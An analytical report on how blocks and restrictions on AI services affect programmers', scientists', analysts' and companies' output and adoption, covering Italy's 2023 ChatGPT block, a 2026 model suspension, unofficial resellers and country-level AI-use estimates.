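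*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released three weeks into Italy's block on ChatGPT, compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, about 8,000 people in total. It measured output by releases, meaning finished versions of a program that others can download. On a normal day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer published a release. In Italy, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had spent those two days finding ways around the block.

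That result was always fragile. Releases are rare, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change, even among the same users.

In their 2024 version, which replaced the earlier one, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after it began. They found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians were about a third less likely than usual to close an "issue" (a bug report or request for improvement) on a given day.

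Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they couldn't recognize. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people reading its answers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have distracted these users.

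Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They counted new projects, changes to code, and pull requests, which are proposals to add a change to a project. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so each lost about 1.5 over the four weeks. The quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently lost 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

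Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies, arguing that four days are too few to show an effect on work that takes weeks. But they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the block, which includes the same four days, so length can't be the main reason. The two teams also defined experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which includes people with six years on the site. They mostly measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much people did. Someone who worked every day but wrote half as much code would look unaffected by the first measure and badly affected by the second. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they counted activity instead, so the conflict over beginners remains unexplained.

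The 6.4% figure is the better estimate of the block's effect on output, because it covers the whole block and because the Italian and comparison groups moved together in the eight weeks before the block. It is still uncertain, because output was down 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in successive weeks, and only the first of these drops is clearly different from zero. The fourth week included the Italian holiday of April 25, a Tuesday. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for official holidays, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

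Some of their other results are harder to attribute to ChatGPT. They report that access to it increased "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the block. It rose after ChatGPT came back, to above its level before the block, when Italians also had access. Most of the rise came in the last two weeks of the study, so something else that happened in Italy in May may have caused it. They also found that Italians started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

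### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, looked for the effect of the block on share prices. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the European Union and in Britain. Between March 31 and April 28, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI, mainly information and professional services, lost about 8.7% relative to their foreign counterparts. Other ways of measuring exposure gave losses of 6.8% to 9.2%. Small companies lost about 7% relative to large ones, and young companies lost a similar amount relative to old ones.

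The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that losing ChatGPT hurt small companies that were using it to catch up, which helped their larger competitors.

A loss of almost 9% is far too large to come from four weeks without a chatbot. Even if a company worth 15 times its yearly profit had earned nothing during the four-week block, it should have lost only about 0.5% of its value. Investors were probably reacting to something longer-lasting, such as the prospect of strict AI rules in Italy. This would also explain why the exposed companies' share prices showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT came back.

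The case of Expert.AI, an Italian data-analysis company, supports the same conclusion. Its shares fell about 8% on the day of the announcement. It had recently launched a product that included OpenAI's technology, but such products normally run on the API, which OpenAI had not switched off. Other news may also explain part of the 9%. The calculation gives large companies more weight, so events at a few of them could move the result. Bertomeu and colleagues did check that exposed companies' shares had not fallen in the same way in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt.

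Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts in other countries who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the block, the chance that the analysts in Italy published any forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the others. This work became the main subject of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Software that detects AI-written text indicated that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. The Easter holiday wouldn't explain that difference, though it could have reduced the number of forecasts from Italy overall.

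The loss seems to have affected analysts more clearly than experienced programmers. One reason may be that banks and other large companies often forbid employees to install tools for getting around a block, while programmers working from home can install them freely.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a US export order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), customers kept access to all of its models except Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. The best remaining model was Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28.

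Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the withdrawal to test whether a better model gets more work finished. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can sign a programmer's work with the name of the model that helped. Hua compared the merge rates of 297 GitHub developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 in its first three days with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had not named Fable 5. The merge rate is the share of pull requests accepted into the project within seven days.

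The developers moved to the next-best model almost immediately. Fable 5's share of their signed pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8 instead. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, after accounting for changes among the other developers. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. They also opened no fewer pull requests while Fable 5 was unavailable. Each developer averaged 4.8 a day before it came out, 5.0 while it was unavailable and 5.2 after it returned.

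However, the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 existed, these developers already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. Hua can't rule out an effect of 4.3 points, which would mean that Fable 5 got more than half of the remaining pull requests merged in that time.

The developers were also judging their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the author was satisfied, but not whether the code was good or how long it took to write. A developer who spent an extra hour correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes and then accepted the result would count as unaffected.

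Hua also found no effect on measures that had more room to change. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about three quarters and did not change, with an interval of about 6 percentage points either way. Developers reversed 0.3% of merged changes within 30 days, whichever of the two models had helped write them.

The sample is also narrow. It covers only public code, and only about 1% of the merged pull requests written with Claude Code name a model in their description. During the suspension, 6.7% of the 297 developers' pull requests carried any signature from Claude. We can't tell which tool the developers used for the rest, and some may have switched to a rival company's best model. The 74.6% is therefore a share of a small and perhaps unusual part of their work.

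The developers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so they had built very little around it. When it came back, only 26.9% of their signed pull requests named it. Some developers may not have missed it, but the low share could also reflect Anthropic's limits on subscribers' use of Fable 5, which lasted until July 7, and its release of another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30.

To get a more precise answer, Hua looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers switched to a newer Claude model. Among the 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. These developers chose when to switch, and almost all of their work was already being merged, so this analysis shares the main weakness of the first one. Still, it makes a large gain in the merge rate unlikely.

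### How far back did losing Fable 5 set people?

Opus 4.8 was only 12 days older than Fable 5, but the difference in ability was larger than that suggests. SWE-Bench Pro is a test in which a model has to solve programming problems taken from real projects. Anthropic's own results, collected by Hua, are:

| Model | Released in 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 53.4% |
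| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 89.9% |

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points. The Opus models took 70 days to gain about that much between February and April, and they came within a point of Fable 5's score 45 days after Fable 5 was released. Losing Fable 5 therefore set its users back by roughly one and a half to two and a half months, a little less than the three-month lag of the best open-weight models.

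The suspension is therefore a rough test of how much a short capability lag slows people who use AI for programming. The slowdown was probably not zero, but it was too small to detect. Hua cites an experiment by Merali, who gave people consulting, data analysis and management tasks and found that each year of progress in models cut the time they needed by about 8%. At that rate, a lag of three months makes work take about 2% longer. An effect of that size would not be detectable in Hua's data, because the estimated change in merged pull requests per week after an upgrade has an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

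These figures may not hold for longer lags. Hua attributes the small effect to developers mostly giving AI agents tasks that the older model can already do. A two-year-old model would not handle most of those tasks the way a two-month-old one does. The effect of a lag may therefore stay small at first, then grow quickly once the available models can't do the tasks people rely on AI for.

### Losing one supplier

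A country that loses one of the three leading American suppliers is in much the same position as Fable 5's users, because the other two offer something nearly as good. Its programmers would probably lose at most a few percent of their output.

Fable 5's users had an unusually easy switch, though. They kept the same company, account and coding tool, and only had to choose a different model. If Anthropic refused to serve a country at all, its customers there would lose Opus as well as Fable. They would have to open accounts with another company, rewrite their instructions for the new model and test every product they had built on the old one. A programmer might do this in an afternoon, while a bank could need months to approve a new supplier. Most of this work comes at the start, so a sudden cut is more disruptive than one announced in advance. Neither the Italian studies nor Hua measured the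 effort of switching companies.

### Losing all of them

Italy's ChatGPT block is the closest thing to a precedent for a country losing every AI supplier, but it was mild. Italians kept access to Bing, Copilot and the API, the block lasted only four weeks, and most people expected ChatGPT to return.

AI also did much less of the work in 2023. The 6.4% fall in output is an average over all Italian GitHub users in the study, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it, which is a guess, those who lost it produced about 26% less. If 80% of a country's programmers use AI today and each would produce 26% less without it, average output would fall by about 20%, three times the Italian figure. The loss would almost certainly be larger, because a chatbot in 2023 answered questions, while an agent in 2026 can write the whole code change.

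The argument that beginners might be better off without AI is also weaker now. It depended on ChatGPT giving wrong answers to half of the programming questions people asked it, and the models of 2026 are far more reliable. Beginners are now more likely to lose the most, as Bonabi and colleagues found. Anyone who started programming after 2022 may never have done the job without AI, so if it were switched off, they would lose a tool and have to learn skills they had never needed.

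Few countries would be left with nothing, because open-weight models would remain. A country that lost every foreign service but had enough computers to run a good open-weight model would lag by some months rather than return to 2022. Its losses would be closer to those of Fable 5's users than to Italy's. A country without enough computers would be worse off than Italy was.

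## How much use survives a block?

A block stops most casual users and probably many companies, but people with a strong reason to use the service often reach it anyway. By August 2023, scientists in China were using ChatGPT on their papers about twice as often as scientists in countries that OpenAI served. But people who go through unofficial resellers sometimes get a different model from the one advertised.

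### Scientists in China

Surveys are a poor way to measure use of a blocked service because people may not admit to it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) instead looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. *Quantitative Science Studies* published their work in 2025.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, wrote in a recognizable style, overusing words like "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish 25,000 abstracts that scientists had written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The classifier uses four standard text-sorting methods to estimate the probability that ChatGPT edited an abstract, and flags the abstract if the average estimate is above 50%.

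The detector was more accurate than two commercial detectors, both on abstracts it had not seen before and on a set that included 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI. It also flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough rate of false alarms. In biology and medicine, this rate was about the same for countries with and without legal access. In computing, physics and related fields, it was lower for countries without access. The comparison between countries matters because AI detectors often mistake the English of non-native speakers for machine writing.

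By August 2023, the classifier flagged 22.3% of preprints from China, compared with 11.1% from countries with legal access. Rates in other countries without access fell in between. The main analysis counted a preprint as lacking access only if none of its authors worked in a supported country, so co-authors with legal accounts can't explain the difference.

Domestic chatbots can't explain much of the gap either. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese one, was open only to invited users until August 31, 2023, after the gap had appeared. Google's chatbot and the other main foreign alternatives were generally restricted in the same places as ChatGPT.

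Bao and colleagues also considered whether use would have been even higher without the block. Chinese scientists write their papers in a foreign language, so they may want ChatGPT more than American or British scientists do. The researchers therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence the restrictions reduced use.

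This comparison can't rule out a moderate effect, because scientists in China may want ChatGPT more than scientists in South Korea do. If 30% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the block, the block cut use by a quarter, even though the Chinese rate was still double that of countries with access.

The timing also suggests that the block had some effect at first. In the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, use in biology and medicine was the same in countries with and without access. In computing, physics and related fields, it was about 2 points lower in countries without access, though this could be chance. Use became higher in the countries without access only later. If Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT more from the start, the block may have limited their use for a few months, until unofficial access became easy to buy.

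The figures count the papers written with ChatGPT's help, but not how much their authors used it. Polishing an abstract takes one request, so a scientist who borrowed a colleague's access twice a year would be counted the same as one who used it all day. The benefit also seems to have been small. Preprints with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads, but they did not get significantly more citations or appear in better journals.

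### Programmers in Russia and China

Evidence on programmers points the other way. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT came out, presumably because people were asking the chatbot instead.

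One study compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because ChatGPT was still bad at mathematics. By the end of April 2023, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the four. If programmers in Russia and China had switched to ChatGPT as quickly as everyone else, their sites should have lost posts too, so the restrictions probably kept many of them from using it.

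However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose the Russian and Chinese sites on the assumption that the restrictions worked, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe how many of those sites' users had access anyway. Their estimate also holds without the two sites. Another possible explanation is that Russian programmers who got hold of ChatGPT read English well and were already posting on the main site, in which case their departure would not show up on the Russian one.

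The two studies can both be right, because they cover people with different needs. A scientist who has to publish in English gets a clear benefit from a single successful request every few months. A programmer would have to use ChatGPT many times a day to replace a free website that works well enough, and a slow or unreliable connection would make that annoying. The dates may also matter, since the comparison of programming sites ended in May 2023 and the 22% figure for Chinese preprints is from August.

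Both studies cover a period when people in China and Russia had hardly any good substitutes for ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison beyond May 2023, partly because models that later became available in Russia and China made sites there unsuitable as a comparison group. Good domestic models give people less reason to put up with the cost and trouble of reaching a foreign one, so the share of Chinese scientists who still use ChatGPT is probably a poor guide to how many use AI.

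### Who takes the trouble?

China's firewall provides a longer record of who gets past a block. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015, of whom 331 already used a VPN or similar tool. These tools were free or cost up to $25 a month, so nearly all the students could afford one.

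The researchers then gave a random group of the students who did not already have a tool a free 18-month subscription to one of the best available. Only 55% activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the tool hardly used it afterwards, so roughly 40% of the group became regular users. At the elite university, where 22% of participants already had a tool, free access for everyone would have raised the share to only about 53% (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.40).

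| Group | Date | Share getting past the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users in China | About 2010 | About 3% |
| Participants at the lower-ranked university | 2015 | 3.4% |
| Participants at the elite university | 2015 | 22% |
| People who were already using Instagram in China | After the 2014 block | About 53% |

The students who used the free tool mostly wanted useful or entertaining websites. They spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, including 17.5 minutes on Google and 9 on YouTube. Fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Some became interested after Chen and Yang paid them $2.50 for each correct answer in a few quizzes about it, and they kept reading it for more than a year after the quizzes ended. Chen and Yang concluded that demand for foreign news was low more because students underestimated its value than because they feared the government.

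A chatbot is much more like Google than like a foreign newspaper, so more people would probably make an effort to reach it. But the result about underestimated value may still apply. Someone who has only used a free domestic chatbot may not know what a newer foreign model could do for them, and so may see little reason to pay for access.

People who lose a service they already use behave differently. China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, and Chen and Yang cite this as a sudden block that increased demand for tools to get around the firewall. In one day, a VPN app rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Judging by posts tagged with a location, about half of Instagram's users in mainland China kept using it, and they tended to be those who had received the most likes and comments.

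So the block still removed about half of the users within days. Older blocks with good domestic substitutes leave far fewer users. By 2014, Twitter had been blocked in mainland China for five years, and most people there used the domestic service Weibo instead. By a rough estimate, 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a typical day that year, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where it was open.

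Italy's ChatGPT block seems to have had a similar effect to the Instagram block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with the rest of the European Union and found that Google searches about VPNs and use of Tor, software for anonymous browsing, rose significantly in the first week. Bonabi and colleagues found that searches for "VPN" returned to their earlier level once the block ended, which suggests that people wanted VPNs for ChatGPT. But the search data cover all Italian internet users, and neither team could measure how many people kept their access.

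### What resellers deliver

Many people reach a blocked model by paying an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services and 187 academic papers that had relied on them, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where the models' makers restrict access.

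Zhang and colleagues began their search with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 whose published code called a commercial model, and 21 of these (23%) used a reseller. This is a high share for researchers whose results depend on knowing which model they tested.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular reseller services. They asked each model a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the answers matched the right model but differed from it by an unusual amount. In tests on models whose identity was known, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled ones, so probably fewer than one of the 11 mismatches is a false alarm.

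Some of the mismatches were serious. Two of the three resellers that advertised GPT-5, one of the best models at the time, appeared to deliver GLM-4-9B, an open-weight Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run for free on a good home computer. Two resellers also replaced DeepSeek's reasoning model with a weaker DeepSeek model that doesn't reason before answering.

In four of the mismatches, the model was larger or newer than the one the customer had ordered. But one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and delivered what looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash.

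Even the right model could perform badly through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its answers identified it as the real model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. Results also varied between services, and a higher price did not predict better results. On science and mathematics tests, one reseller's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the official APIs on average, while another's was almost 10 points lower.

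The three services may not be typical of the other 14, and resellers often change their suppliers. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper came out. The resellers also swapped DeepSeek's models, which people in China can use legally, so the problem isn't limited to blocked models. But a block makes it harder to avoid. A German customer who suspects a reseller of cheating can buy directly from OpenAI, while a Chinese customer has to find another reseller, which may also cheat.

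People who pay for GPT-5 and get GLM-4-9B appear to have got around the block, but they are using a model more than a year behind the frontier, much further behind than the best domestic model. Counting everyone in a blocked country who thinks they use an American model therefore overstates how much frontier capability gets through.

### Companies, casual users and specialists

Companies have more to lose than individuals by going around a block. Zhang and colleagues could not identify who ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Such resellers often have no service guarantee or privacy policy, and they break the model makers' terms. A bank could hardly send its loan files to one, and a company with foreign investors or auditors might have trouble explaining the payments.

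There is little direct evidence on companies. Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported a brief drop in software releases in Italy, but only among programmers who listed an employer or other organization. This may mean that companies were slower to work around the block, but the result was fragile.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code on GitHub. They estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 11.7% of the Python functions contributed from China and 15.4% of those from Russia, compared with 21.6% from India, about 24% from France and Germany, and 30.1% from the United States. They suggest that restrictions may matter more for coding inside companies than for individuals' use of chatbots.

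That would explain why China was ahead in polished abstracts and behind in AI-written code. But many Chinese programmers use Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub, so the sample may not represent them well. France and Germany also trailed the United States by 6 or 7 points without any block, so restrictions could explain only part of China's gap.

Casual users are the easiest to stop. Most will not pay for a tool to get around the block, many would not use a free one, and they have little reason to try if a domestic chatbot can handle tasks like planning a holiday. A determined specialist, such as a scientist with a paper to publish, will pay and will try another reseller if the first one fails.

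Import-side restrictions therefore have a better chance of success than supply-side ones. A government that bans a foreign chatbot to keep the public from using it can mostly succeed, because most people won't bother to get around the ban. A supplier that withholds a model to keep advanced capability from foreign laboratories or armed forces is trying to stop the users with the most money, skill and motivation. A laboratory that wants a model's answers for distillation can also test whether a reseller is selling access to the real model, which an ordinary customer can't easily do.

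## Do people in blocked countries use less AI, or different AI?

The main American chatbots have no official service in China, Iran, Belarus, Russia or Cuba. People there clearly use different AI from people elsewhere, but it is much less clear that fewer of them use it. The only estimates that cover nearly every country come from Microsoft, whose data are weakest for China, Russia and Iran. Most local counts in China and Russia are two to four times as high as Microsoft's estimates.

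### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose owners let it collect usage data. Misra and colleagues, who designed the measure, calculate the share of active users who visited at least one of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. An active user has at least 90 minutes of recorded use a month, which Our World in Data explains can be for anything, not just AI.

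The next steps adjust for people without computers and for phone use. Suppose 20% of a country's active Windows users visit an AI tool, and 40% of working-age people have a computer. Then 8% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much of the country's internet traffic as computers do, Misra and colleagues assume that 1.5 times as many people use AI on a phone, or 12%. Because some people use AI on both, they estimate the overlap by multiplying the two shares, which gives about 1%, and subtract it from the total. The country's AI user share is then 19%.

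In this example, only the 20% comes from observing AI use. The phone figure is estimated entirely from how people use the internet in general, so the method would undercount AI use in a country where it happens mainly in phone apps.

Misra and colleagues mix the world average into their estimates for countries where few people share their data. If a country's users share data at half the average rate, half of its estimate comes from the world average. A country where 4% of observed users visit AI tools, in a world where 16% do, would then get an estimate of 10%. This makes the estimates more stable but hides some of the difference between countries. Turkmenistan, which censors its internet heavily, has no estimate of its own. Microsoft gave it a regional average of 5.6% for the second half of 2025, the same as Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

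### Lower use, on Microsoft's figures

The table shows AI adoption estimates from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) beside GDP per person from Misra and colleagues. The world average for adoption was 16.3%.

| Country | Main American chatbots officially available | GDP per person | AI user share, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | $12,614 | 16.3% |
| Iran | No | $4,466 | 10.7% |
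| Belarus | No | $7,829 | 8.4% |
| Russia | No | $13,817 | 8.0% |
| Cuba | No | No figure | 6.1% |
| Poland | Yes | $22,057 | 28.5% |
| Türkiye | Yes | $13,106 | 14.6% |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | $12,919 | 13.7% |
| Ukraine | Yes | $5,070 | 9.0% |

Income explains much of the variation in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks by GDP per person and by AI user share, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Poland is a poor comparison for Russia because its GDP per person is 60% higher. Kazakhstan and Türkiye are better comparisons because their incomes are within 7% of Russia's. Their AI user shares are 71% and 83% higher than Russia's. Mexico, whose income almost equals Russia's, has an AI user share of 17.8%.

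China also has a similar income, and it uses AI more than Kazakhstan and Türkiye do, even though OpenAI and the Chinese government both restrict access to ChatGPT there. So restrictions from both sides don't have to mean low use, at least in a country with good chatbots of its own.

Iran looks ordinary for its region. Iraq, Algeria and Morocco have incomes similar to Iran's and no comparable block, and their shares are between 10.9% and 12.0%. Jordan has almost exactly Iran's income and a share of 27.0%, but that is unusually high for a country of its wealth.

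Belarus could support either view. Georgia and Armenia are both slightly richer than Belarus, and American companies serve both. Georgia's share is 18.2% and Armenia's is 6.6%, so two neighbors can differ by more than ten points even when neither is blocked.

Cuba's share is even lower than Haiti's 7.6%. Lack of internet access explains little of this, because only 7.9% of Cubans who were online used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 24.0% in the Dominican Republic.

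War can also keep use low. Ukraine has official access to ChatGPT, but its AI user share fell from 9.1% to 9.0% during 2025. Jamaica was the only other country on Microsoft's list where the share fell. Ukraine is also poor, and millions of Ukrainians have moved abroad since 2022, which makes its working-age population hard to estimate. Russia is at war as well, so the war, rather than who supplies its chatbots, may explain part of its shortfall.

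### Russian counts

Microsoft's estimate for Russia rose to 9.5% in the first quarter of 2026, still close to its estimates for Cameroon and Kenya. *Microsoft занизила место России в рейтинге стран мира по применению генеративного ИИ* (Эксперт, 2026), a column by Andrei Neznamov in a Russian business magazine, argues that the true share is 30% to 40%. Neznamov runs an AI center at Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat chatbot, so he has an interest in a higher number. But most of his explanation for why Microsoft undercounts users is convincing.

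Microsoft ended its official business in Russia in 2022, and its Edge browser had only an 11.8% share there by July 2025. Russians also use AI through phone apps, smart speakers, televisions and Telegram bots, none of which count as visits to an AI website on a Windows computer. Neznamov adds that many Russians don't agree to share their data. If anything, that should raise Microsoft's estimate, because mixing in the world average raises the figure for a country with low use.

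Neznamov's main evidence is a poll by VTsIOM, a Russian pollster, in which 51% of internet users said they had used AI in the past year. Of these, 35% used it regularly, 37% used it now and then, and 28% were just trying it. Neznamov guessed how many in each group would have used it within a given quarter and arrived at 33% to 38%. Counting only the regular users gives about 18% of internet users, or 17% of the whole population, which is still nearly twice Microsoft's figure.

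Neznamov also cites a December 2025 study by the advertising company MTS AdTech and the media-monitoring company Medialogia. It found that 32 million Russians had opened chatbots through browsers or official apps, equal to about a third of the working-age population. Some were probably children or pensioners, so the share among working-age people would be a little lower.

The audience-research company Mediascope found that 26% of Russians aged 12 and over used an AI service in October 2025, and 5% used one on an average day. According to TASS's *26% of Russians use AI at least once per month*, the monthly share was 52% among 12- to 17-year-olds and 9% among people over 65. The 26% figure is the most useful Russian estimate because it covers a defined age group over a single month, but it is about three times Microsoft's figure for the half-year that includes that October.

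One Russian estimate is much closer to Microsoft's. *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) reports a study by the mobile operator Beeline, which estimates that one Russian in nine (about 11%) uses AI. Beeline used aggregated data, probably from its own network, so it may miss much of what people do over their home internet.

### Chinese counts

China's official internet survey found that 42.8% of the population used generative AI at the end of 2025. Microsoft's figure for the second half of that year was 16.3%, but it is a share of people aged 15 to 64 rather than of the whole population.

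Converting both percentages into numbers of people makes them comparable. Misra and colleagues equate a 20% share in China with about 195 million users, which implies a working-age population of about 975 million. Microsoft's 16.3% of that population is about 159 million people, and the survey's 42.8% of 1.4 billion is about 600 million.

Age can't explain that gap. About 425 million people in China are under 15 or over 64. Even if all of them used AI, the survey's total would still include 175 million working-age users, more than Microsoft's estimate.

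The data company QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in China in May 2026. App counts can exaggerate use because they include people who opened an app once and gave up, and surveys can exaggerate it because some respondents may be thinking of AI summaries in their search results. But these are different errors, and both counts are more than three times Microsoft's.

Microsoft's list of tools is probably a large part of the reason. The 19 tools include DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao or Moonshot's Kimi. Someone who uses only Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, doesn't count as an AI user.

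There is a hint of this in Microsoft's numbers. China's share reached 20% during 2025, measured as a three-month average, but Microsoft's later reports give 16.3% for the second half of the year and 16.4% for the first quarter of 2026. Some of the difference may come from averaging over different periods. The rest would mean either that tens of millions of Chinese people stopped using AI within months, or that they moved from DeepSeek to apps Microsoft doesn't track. The second fits the Chinese counts much better.

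| Source | Country and period | What makes someone a user | Share of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Russia, second half of 2025 | A visit to one of 19 tools, scaled up from Windows computers | Ages 15 to 64 | 8.0% |
| Beeline | Russia, first quarter of 2026 | AI use in the operator's data | All Russians | About 11% |
| Mediascope | Russia, October 2025 | Use within the month | Ages 12 and over | 26% |
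| MTS AdTech and Medialogia | Russia, December 2025 | Opening a chatbot in a browser or official app | Ages 15 to 64 | 33% to 34% |
| VTsIOM | Russia, past year | Saying they had used AI at least once | Internet users | 51% |
| Microsoft | China, second half of 2025 | A visit to one of 19 tools, scaled up from Windows computers | Ages 15 to 64 | 16.3% |
| Official survey | China, end of 2025 | Saying they use generative AI | Whole population | 42.8% |
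| QuestMobile | China, May 2026 | Use of an AI app within the month | A count of people | 499 million |

Neither Microsoft's figures nor the local ones can establish whether people in China and Russia use less AI than people in countries of similar income. Neznamov puts Russia among the world's top 20 countries by comparing his figure of 30% to 40% with Microsoft's estimates for Britain and the United States. But data from phone apps and polls would probably show more users in those countries too, so his comparison probably ranks Russia too high. A fair ranking would need the same method everywhere, with a list of tools that includes the popular ones in each country.

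The evidence is clearer for China than for Russia. About 500 million people in China use AI apps every month, so it is hard to argue that the blocks have left the country with few AI users. For Russia, the answer depends on whether 11% or 26% is the more accurate estimate of AI use. Microsoft's early 2026 estimate for Kazakhstan, 15.9%, falls between the two and may also be an undercount.

Microsoft does not warn of limited data for Belarus or Cuba, so their low figures deserve more trust. Still, many Belarusians probably use the same Russian phone apps and Telegram bots that Microsoft misses in Russia. Iran's AI use is the hardest to estimate, because Microsoft has limited data there and no count comparable to Mediascope's or QuestMobile's exists to check it against.

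None of these figures fully captures hidden use through VPNs and resellers. A reseller's website isn't one of the 19 tools, for instance.

### Growth

Microsoft's estimates of AI use in most of the blocked countries have grown quickly. The table compares the first half of 2025 with the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft calculated the growth rates for Iran, Türkiye, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia from unrounded shares, so they differ slightly from rates calculated from the rounded shares.

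| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 9.6% | 12.6% | 31% |
| Türkiye | 13.4% | 17.4% | 30% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 9.6% | 28% |
| Kazakhstan | 12.7% | 15.9% | 26% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.7% | 18% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18% |
| Poland | 26.4% | 31.0% | 17% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 6% |
| Ukraine | 9.1% | 9.4% | 3% |

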